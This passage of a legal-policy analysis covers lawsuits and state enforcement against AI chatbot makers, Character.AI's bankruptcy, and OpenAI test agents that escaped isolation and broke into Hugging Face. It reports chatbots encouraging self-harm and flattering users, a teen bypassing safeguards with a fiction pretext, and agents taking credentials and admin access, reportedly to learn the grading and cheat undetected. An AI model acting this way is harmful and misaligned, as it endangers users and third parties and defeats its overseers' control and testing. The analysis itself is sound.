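Conway accepted, for some of Garcia's claims, the theory that the Character.AI chatbot is a product, but only in deciding not to dismiss them. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so Garcia had not yet had to prove anything. Two descriptions of the ruling seem to conflict, but each is partly right. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* presents the product question as decided, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product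 Liability Claims* describes it as open.

The distinction between the app and its words would also have been hard to apply at trial. A missing age check is plainly part of the app's design. A chatbot's repeated declarations of love may be too, but users experience them only as words.

The ruling on speech was just as provisional. Conway only declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The company's speech defence might have succeeded later, once the court had evidence about how the chatbot produced its replies. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's case, went further than Conway did and wrote in its summary that the outputs "are not protected speech" because no human intended them.

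Google and the founders also remained in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google gave Character.AI substantial help while knowing about the dangers. Keeping Google as a defendant was important because it could afford to pay a large award and a start-up might not be able to.

In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' claims (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the agreement included Character.AI's founders and covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available.

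A settlement may have been the best outcome for Garcia, but it left no ruling on whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the vast majority of viable tort claims end this way, which slows the development of the law. That delay is a problem for anyone who, like Dickinson, expects courts to work out AI rules case by case.

### Raine and First County Bank

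The suits against OpenAI raise many of the same questions. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

Their case shows how useful a developer's records can be to a plaintiff. According to the parents' complaint, as Orlins summarises it in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet the conversations continued. If the figures are right, OpenAI had information that could have led it to step in. Such monitoring protects users if the company acts on it, but if the company does nothing, the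 records become evidence of carelessness. A company worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer not to monitor, as Ramakrishnan fears.

In its answer, OpenAI relies partly on the same conversations. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around the chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be developing a character for a story. Thubron adds in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, according to OpenAI, Raine told the chatbot he had first had suicidal thoughts at age 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. Those facts would support an argument that something other than ChatGPT caused his death. They could also help his parents, because a reasonable developer would take more care with a user who discloses a long history of suicidal thoughts.

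*First County Bank v. OpenAI* involves a victim who was not talking to the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank is suing as executor of Adams's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the bank alleges ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Soelberg's own estate alleges in a separate federal suit that the chatbot told him his mother was spying on him.

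The bank has to show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who was not its customer, and that Soelberg's crime does not relieve the company of responsibility. OpenAI disputed a similar duty in a case over a mass shooting in Canada, arguing that it should not have to warn the authorities about a user's threats as a psychotherapist would (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. That difference is a reason to limit the duty, but it is less persuasive if the company's own monitoring has already identified a user as dangerous.

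In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss the federal suit over Soelberg's death, ruling that it could proceed at the same time as the suit over his mother's. He reasoned that ChatGPT might have encouraged violence against others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, so a decision in one case might not settle the other. He did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

The state cases are moving slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. The coordinated litigation includes Raine and First County Bank. By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the court was still planning how to handle them. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*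 (2026) reported that lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

Courts can act faster when a plaintiff asks them to prevent an injury. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions. She told the court she was in immediate danger, and within days a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Existing law can therefore address harm that has not yet happened. But the judge could act because one known person was facing a threat from another. A possible future attack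 on an electric grid would rarely give anyone such a specific claim.

### What developers argue in their defence

Older internet companies' best defence has been Section 230, which shields them from liability for what their users post. A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to that protection because its own model generates the replies. Character.AI had a somewhat better argument than OpenAI, since its users wrote the descriptions of many characters, but its motion to dismiss in Garcia relied on the First Amendment instead.

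Plaintiffs also argue that Section 230 does not protect a company's design choices. Mondaq's examples are a chatbot's human-like manner, its lasting memory of users and its attempts to keep them talking. The argument is borrowed from litigation against social media companies. In a *Minute Order* (2026), the California judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected Meta's argument that Section 230 barred a suit by a user known as K.G.M. Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but that young users could sue for negligence. If other courts take the same approach to chatbots, families could lose on product liability and still sue for negligence.

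The free-speech defence should depend on whether the chatbot supplied facts or persuaded the user to act. OpenAI faces three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot, and that ChatGPT is not a product. The argument about facts is strongest where the killer could have found the same information in a library. It does not address an allegation that a chatbot persuaded a particular user to act, which is closer to what the Raine family and First County Bank allege.

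In Raine, OpenAI also argues that Raine's death resulted from his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms of service forbid users to seek advice about suicide. But misuse usually defeats a claim only if the company could not have foreseen it, and the ban suggests that OpenAI expected some users to seek such advice. A jury could still assign part of the blame to the user, which in California would reduce the damages but not defeat the claim.

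OpenAI's terms also bar users from treating its output as their only source of factual information. Such a clause may help OpenAI defend against a claim by a business that relied on a wrong figure. It is much less useful against a minor, who can usually cancel a contract, and it cannot bind someone like Suzanne Adams, who was not a party to her son's agreement with OpenAI.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a bank while carrying out an innocent instruction, its developer cannot blame the theft on the agent as an independent wrongdoer.

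AB 316 stops a developer from shifting the blame to its software, but it preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could still argue that nobody could have predicted the break-in, and support this with much the same evidence that it would have used to show that the agent acted on its own. AB 316 also does not make the developer strictly liable for what its software does, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or a defect.

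### Losses without a physical injury

The general duty of care is much narrower when nobody suffers physical injury or property damage. Courts usually bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, partly because one mistake can cost many people money. They also restrict claims for emotional harm, for example by limiting them to people who were in physical danger or saw a close relative get hurt.

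Three of the lawsuits that families and users filed against OpenAI in November 2025 allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions so severe that people needed inpatient psychiatric care. The hospital stays help show that the harm was serious, but a court may still ask whether a delusion counts as a physical injury. If a human had deliberately driven someone into that state, the victim could sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires intent or recklessness, which is hard to prove against a company whose model behaved in a way nobody there wanted.

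The same problem arises when the loss is financial. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine that a user asks a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts without being told to. Neither the user nor the developer intended a theft, and the model cannot be a defendant. Unless a court makes an exception to the usual rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss, the account holders may be unable to recover from anyone, even if the developer was careless.

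Ramakrishnan would fill this gap by widening the developer's duty of care. If a model causes financial or emotional harm through behavior that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as fraud or extortion, the victim could sue the developer for negligence. Developers would not become liable for every bad investment tip, because an honest mistake is not serious wrongdoing. The delusion cases are harder to classify, because a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions for weeks may do as much damage as a cruel human could, but each reply may look like ordinary politeness.

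Defamation law covers harm to reputation, but it has so far done little for people whom chatbots have misdescribed. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a federal lawsuit (Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The journalist who received the false statement had not believed it, and Walters could not show any real loss. The ruling therefore gives little indication of how a court would treat someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false statement.

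Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. If AI-generated lies distort an election, everyone in the state may be worse off, but few people could show an individual injury that a court would compensate.

### When the model's behaviour is evidence enough

Victims with a recognised injury may still fail to prove breach, because they cannot find out what went wrong inside a model. Product liability law already has a partial answer in the malfunction doctrine. For example, if the brakes on a new car fail on its first drive, a jury can infer that the car was defective, and the driver need not identify the faulty part.

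Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence. A plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless if the model behaved much as a human would in committing a crime or an intentional tort, or if it clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. In the bank-hacking example, the account holders would only have to show that the model broke into their accounts, without finding the flaw in its training.

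The proposal would make the most difference where outsiders know least. A developer that did not explain such a break-in would risk losing the case, so it would have a reason to produce records of its testing and safeguards. If those records showed reasonable care, the jury could find in its favour, whereas under strict liability reasonable care would not be a defence.

The separation might be less clear in practice. Nobody can yet train a model that never misbehaves, so a careful developer could face many trials over rare failures and settle cases it deserved to win. But the developer also holds most of the evidence needed to tell whether it was careful. There is a good argument that the developer should bear the cost of that uncertainty, because it built the model and can test it.

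In Raine, the proposed rule would help the parents prove breach, since a person who encouraged a teenager to kill himself would be committing a serious wrong. They would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death, which OpenAI disputes. Wan's parents would need to rely on expectations of safe performance, because bad advice is not much like a crime. OpenAI would probably reply that users should not expect a chatbot to manage their prescriptions. The proposal works best for agents that steal, hack or threaten people, and less well for the conversations behind most current suits.

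Abraham and Sharkey would match the legal rule to the setting, so they need not rely on negligence alone. They could apply product liability to a consumer app and a different rule to a model that a company uses internally. Ramakrishnan prefers one flexible doctrine because the same model can advise a consumer and later act as a programmer's agent. Plaintiffs currently deal with the uncertainty by pleading several theories at once, as Garcia did.

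### When the developer cannot pay

A plaintiff who wins or settles a case collects little if the defendant has run out of money. Character Technologies, once valued at $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the high cost of computing power and staff, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The company had reached preliminary settlements with five families, but F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report based on Reuters coverage, states that the agreements were not final and the families had not received the money.

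National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that a bankruptcy filing generally halts private suits against the company and moves claims for past injuries into a process that the bankruptcy court supervises. People with injury claims normally rank as unsecured creditors, so they share with other unsecured creditors whatever remains after lenders with collateral and the professionals who run the bankruptcy are paid.

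There may not be much money to share. In its court papers, the company listed assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each (Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*). It is selling the app and the ongoing business for $24.7 million in cash to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Disney is paying another $20 million, mostly for a licence to the technology. The two payments total $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of the liabilities.

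The company may have other assets, or insurance that covers some of the claims. But it is still spending money. If it kept losing $8 million a month from the filing until the end of December, when it expects to complete the sales, it would use up more than $20 million. Its costs may have fallen since Disney hired most of its staff.

The families probably cannot get compensation from the buyers instead. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) includes a court notice that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent that the law allows. National Law Review describes a case in which a federal appeals court let the buyer of the airline TWA take its assets free of employees' discrimination claims. A buyer is still liable for its own conduct, so if the app injures a child under its new owner, the family can sue that owner. But Smirks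 and Pangs would not have to compensate families for injuries that happened before the sale.

Sales of this kind can help creditors, because buyers pay more for a business without old lawsuits attached. Before the filing, the company's banker had approached 28 possible buyers and found that they liked the product but that the litigation and regulatory problems put them off. The lawsuits had thus lowered the company's value, which should make other start-ups more careful. But some of that lost value might otherwise have gone to the people who were suing.

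According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the hearing on whether to approve the sales is scheduled for December 7 and 8, 2026. Approval would not determine how much any family receives.

Google's role could therefore be the most important part of the January settlements. A bankruptcy filing does not automatically stop claims against other defendants, and Google could easily pay. The amount it agreed to contribute is not public. If a start-up with no wealthy partner went bankrupt, a family it had harmed could rely only on the bankruptcy process.

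## Consumer-protection suits brought by governments

Families who sue over a death involving a chatbot have to link the company's conduct to that death. A government that sues under consumer-protection law often doesn't, because the law forbids certain business practices even if nobody can identify a person injured by them.

The main federal statute is the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 1914), which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

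### The tests for deceptive and unfair practices

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If the claim is misleading and material, the FTC treats injury as likely and does not have to identify anyone who was harmed.

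Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers although its own tests show that it encourages self-harm. The FTC would need the advertisement, the test results and some reason to think that safety matters to parents, but it would not have to show that any parent believed the advertisement or that any child was harmed.

A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. In a letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) set out three conditions, and Congress wrote a version of them into the act in 1994:

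- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to cause it.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial, so the FTC can act on injuries that no single victim would bother to sue over. The words "likely to cause" also let it act before anyone is hurt. The 1980 letter cites a case against Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The risk was enough for the FTC to bring the case, which ended in a settlement.

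Consumer law therefore covers more future harms than the argument for dividing the work assumes, but it is unclear how many more. The FTC wrote that "a significant risk of concrete harm" can be enough, but also that it does not pursue "merely speculative" harms. If a model has a 2% chance of helping attackers do $10 billion of damage to an electric grid, the expected harm is $200 million. That is certainly substantial, but a court might hold that an event with a 2% chance is not "likely". Razor blades are an easier case because it is obvious how a child would get cut.

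The FTC also wrote that emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, but a risk to health can. A case about a chatbot that encourages self-harm is therefore stronger than one about a chatbot that users become too attached to.

The FTC's penalties for a first offence are weak. If the agency finds a violation after a hearing, it orders the company to stop. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*, a summary of the statute, the company faces fines if it breaks a final order or knowingly breaks an FTC rule. The base fine is $10,000 per violation, since raised for inflation, and each day of disobedience counts as a separate violation. Some state laws, including Florida's, allow a fine for the first violation.

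### Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Altman

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses Altman and five OpenAI companies of advertising ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous. Its ten counts require different kinds of proof.

| Count | Claim | What Florida must show |
|---|---|---|
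| **I** | Unfair practices | The practices offend public policy and are unethical or substantially injure consumers |
| **II** | Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI |
| **III** | Deceptive practices | OpenAI's claims or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers |
| **IV** | Unfair collection of children's data | OpenAI broke federal rules on the privacy of children under 13 |
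| **V, VI** | Negligence and gross negligence | Carelessness, or conscious disregard for safety, caused damage |
| **VII, VIII** | Product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused damage |
| **IX** | Fraudulent misrepresentation (OpenAI only) | Consumers relied on false claims about safety and suffered harm |
| **X** | Public nuisance | OpenAI's conduct harmed public health or disturbed the community |

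The first four counts are brought under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and give the state its main advantage over a private plaintiff. On counts V to IX, Florida has to prove what caused the damage, as the families do. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and it concerns harm to the community as a whole.

Florida's definition of an unfair practice is older than the federal one, and it is broader because it includes immoral conduct. The FTC told senators in 1980 that it had never relied on immorality alone and would not in future. Florida calls OpenAI's conduct "deeply immoral" but also argues that it meets the three-part injury test, so the state could win without persuading a judge that the conduct was immoral.

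Florida's allegations concern OpenAI's advertising, ChatGPT's design and the company's safety testing. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default", and Altman promoted one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says that the company's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use the product. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, also reports allegations that the free version does not check users' ages and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o to about a week to launch before a Google product.

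Florida also cites the deaths of two people in the shooting at Florida State University. According to a victim's widow, the accused gunman had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT. Other examples, including Adam Raine's death in California, come from outside the state. They can help show that OpenAI knew about a danger, but they do not show an injury in Florida.

Florida wants a permanent ban on misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety and on collecting young children's data without notice and parental consent. It also asks for damages, restitution, the company's gains from the practices, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if OpenAI should have known that the practice was unfair or deceptive, so Florida does not have to prove that the company actually knew.

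### The dispute over courts and the request to stop new models

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that the children's privacy count raised a question of federal law. Florida replied that it had cited the federal rules only to show that OpenAI's practices were unfair under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Judge Cannon sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that September. Altman may still argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him personally. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* notes that his lawyers reserved that defence in every federal filing.

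On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). The state cited the break-in at Hugging Face and Altman's remarks calling for countries to cooperate on safety. It argued that OpenAI had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

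OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it had better safeguards. It also said it would work with Florida on industry-wide rules, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. OpenAI later reported that the pause had ended on October 1. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from later that month, mentions the request but no ruling on it.

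If the judge grants the request, OpenAI will face something like the approval requirement in the proposed MONITOR Act, but no statute will set standards for the approver. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is strongest here, because its competitors could keep training. The company can also argue that Florida's consumer statute does not cover training. The statute applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or providing goods and services, and OpenAI has not yet offered an unfinished model to anyone. The nuisance count does not depend on that definition, but Florida would still have to explain how training a model, probably in another state, disturbs the public in Florida.

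The original complaint also cites future harm. In the design-defect count, Florida lists human extinction, which Altman has warned about, among the dangers it says outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. That count seeks damages, which a court cannot award for an extinction that has not happened. The warning better supports an injunction. But if courts treat executives' public warnings as evidence against their companies, executives may give fewer of them, just as Ramakrishnan fears that companies will run fewer tests.

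### The suits by other states

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The Associated Press report *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (WGAU, 2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026) and alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users.

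All eight suits rely on state consumer-protection law. Iowa says ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Idaho wants a court to make OpenAI comply with the Idaho Consumer Protection Act and end its "dangerous activities" (KIVI-TV's *OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT safety, Idaho lawsuit claims*). The states' complaints also extend to hacking, according to the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

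Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The state alleges that OpenAI sold an undertrained product as reliable, and it seeks financial penalties and an injunction (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). In November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

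Arizona is suing OpenAI under the Arizona Consumer Fraud Act, alleging that the company concealed features that made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", as quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. This turns a complaint about design into one about disclosure, so the state does not have to prove that flattery injured a particular user. But OpenAI could answer such a claim in future by disclosing the flattery without changing the chatbot, whereas an unfairness claim would target the design itself.

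In reply to the October suits, OpenAI said that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use the chatbot for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day on it. The unfairness test weighs benefits against injuries, so these figures matter. But the average is a poor guide to the few teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours. A state can also challenge a single practice, such as letting children in without an age check, and OpenAI would then have to defend the benefits of that practice rather than those of ChatGPT as a whole.

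### California's letter to xAI

In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent a letter demanding that xAI, which makes the Grok models, stop creating and spreading sexual images of children and of people who had not consented (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. No judge had approved the demand, and xAI would face a court order only if Bonta sued and won.

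Bonta had evidence that the injuries were already widespread. Users were having Grok "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. One analysis of 20,000 images that xAI had generated between Christmas and New Year's found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

The letter cites criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, a civil law on sexual deepfakes, and California's Unfair Competition Law. This is only partly a success for older law, because California had passed bills in 2024 that explicitly extended the criminal provisions to AI-generated images, including the bills Wiener listed in his reply to Lofgren. The Unfair Competition Law is much older, but it lets the state sue over violations of other statutes, so it becomes more useful when legislators add specific bans.

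### British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

British Columbia's case is not a consumer-protection suit. The province and a local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, 2026, over a shooting that February in Tumbler Ridge, in which the shooter killed eight people, five of them students. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the main claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product, all tort claims.

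The province has unusually specific evidence of carelessness. It alleges that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and that reviewers recommended telling the authorities, but that the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for reporting a threat (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter continued with another one. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

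Because British Columbia is suing over its own losses, it needs to prove that a warning would have prevented the shooting and that the shooting caused its expenses. Those expenses include the emergency response and replacing the school, which never reopened. OpenAI could argue that the province chose to replace the school, so the shooting did not cause that expense.

OpenAI has asked a judge to send earlier suits over the shooting to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that a California court cannot summon the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could testify. OpenAI may want their evidence to show that other people could have stopped the shooter. In a deception case, by contrast, most of the evidence would be OpenAI's own advertisements and test results.

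### What victims and governments would receive

| Action | Compensation sought | Penalties sought | Changes to conduct sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Florida's suit** | Damages and restitution | Up to $10,000 per willful violation, and punitive damages | End misleading safety claims; obtain parents' consent for young children's data; get outside approval for new models |
| **Texas's suit** | None reported | Financial penalties | An injunction under the state's consumer law |
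| **California's letter to xAI** | None | None | Stop creating and spreading the images |
| **British Columbia's suit** | Emergency costs, a new school and a wellness centre | Punitive damages | Safety changes to ChatGPT |

Civil penalties go to the government, so an injured family would still need to file its own lawsuit for compensation. Florida asks for damages on behalf of "the State of Florida and its citizens", but it does not explain how it would distribute them.

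The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. A judge then ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to end the public nuisance and repair its effects. At Florida's maximum rate, 75,000 violations would cost OpenAI $750 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the $850 billion investors had valued it at. But Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of two million users, the maximum would be $20 billion, the sum Trout used to test which developers could survive a sudden liability.

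These penalties would apply even if no disaster followed, like a regulator's fine for skipping a precaution. They are still a poor substitute for a safety rule, because a company can avoid the deception penalty by promising less, as it can under SB 53.

Product changes negotiated in a settlement may help future users more than any payment. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Florida and New Mexico refused to join. The promises did not bind Meta's competitors, though Meta soon urged them to adopt similar measures.

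### Khan's argument and the limits of enforcement

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argues that product liability, tort and consumer-protection law already apply to AI executives, although they talk as if no laws did. She points out that judges have let several cases against AI companies proceed, and she wants state and federal authorities to hold executives accountable for the break-in at Hugging Face.

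She is right that the law offers many claims against these companies, as the state suits show. But the rulings she relies on, like the one in Garcia's case, are early. The break-in is also a harder case for consumer law than a misleading advertisement, because the victim was another company and the models were taking a test at the time. A state could still sue if OpenAI had misled the public about how well it controlled its models, but the offence would be the deception, with the hacking as evidence.

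Khan also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies, so she does not conclude that existing law is enough. Her column supports the first premise of the argument for dividing the work, that existing law covers harms that have already happened, but not the idea that legislators should leave those harms to existing law.

Khan writes in the column that the Trump administration has "stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests". If so, federal consumer law does little to restrain AI companies, however well its wording fits them, which is a serious objection to the column's own advice. The FTC did order seven chatbot companies in September 2025 to describe how they protect children, PPC Land reports, but such an order gathers information without accusing anyone. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order which said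 that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". By the end of October 2026, at least ten states had gone further than the FTC and sued OpenAI.

Federal enforcement was uneven long before AI. According to an official's 2003 history on the FTC's website, the agency overused its unfairness power in the 1970s, alarmed Congress, and then almost entirely avoided using it in the 1990s before reviving it. Anyone relying on consumer law to deal with AI should expect similar swings.

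State attorneys general can make up for some of this, and Florida has sued even though the president, who belongs to the governor's party, favours light regulation. But attorneys general also face limits, including limited staff. Several lawyers from a private firm, Keller Postman, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. Outside lawyers let a state take on a company with far more money, but if their fee depends on the sum they recover, they have a reason to prefer a large payment to a safer product. A group of 42 attorneys general tried sharing the work another way, by jointly issuing a subpoena to OpenAI in June 2026. The subpoena can also help them gather evidence, since most of what the states need to know about ChatGPT's testing is in OpenAI's files.

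## The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they reached it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the attack involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

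Nobody told the agents to do this. In the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, said the agents wanted to learn how OpenAI would grade the test so that they could cheat without getting caught.

The known harm is modest, consisting of the exposed secrets and the cost of investigating the attack and securing the servers again. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint that draws heavily on OpenAI's own report and alleges that the agents obtained confidential information, including login credentials, and gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện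 OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report.

The break-in caused little harm, but it was evidence of a much larger danger. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it, and Salib said that nobody had explained why the agents all stopped at once. Agents with the same skills and as little supervision could attack a hospital or a power company. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, so older law had to deal with both the harm done and the risk of greater harm.

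### Computer-crime law and intent

A person who broke into Hugging Face this way would have committed a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. But no one at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target, and the company did not know about the attack while it was happening.

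Cohen and her co-authors, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think OpenAI could still be liable. They point to an offence that applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless because it told very capable models to exploit software flaws, reduced their safeguards and relied on imperfect isolation.

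That argument has a gap, because this offence requires intentional access and applies recklessness only to the damage. Carelessness about whether the agents might escape would not be enough unless a court treated the agents' intentions as OpenAI's own. Companies act through their employees, so courts normally look for intent in a human mind. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

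The precedents they cite don't fill this gap, because each defendant intended the access, though not the damage, and OpenAI apparently intended neither. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student who designed a self-copying program to enter other people's computers. It spread through university, government and military computers and did more damage than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court let a car owner sue over a software update that Porsche had sent deliberately but that had accidentally caused damage.

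The British law firm Mishcon de Reya gives this difficulty more weight in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). It thinks the conduct would probably be illegal if a human had done it, but that the law is uncertain because no individual directed the agents. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorised access, so it may not cover a company that recklessly releases a system able to hack.

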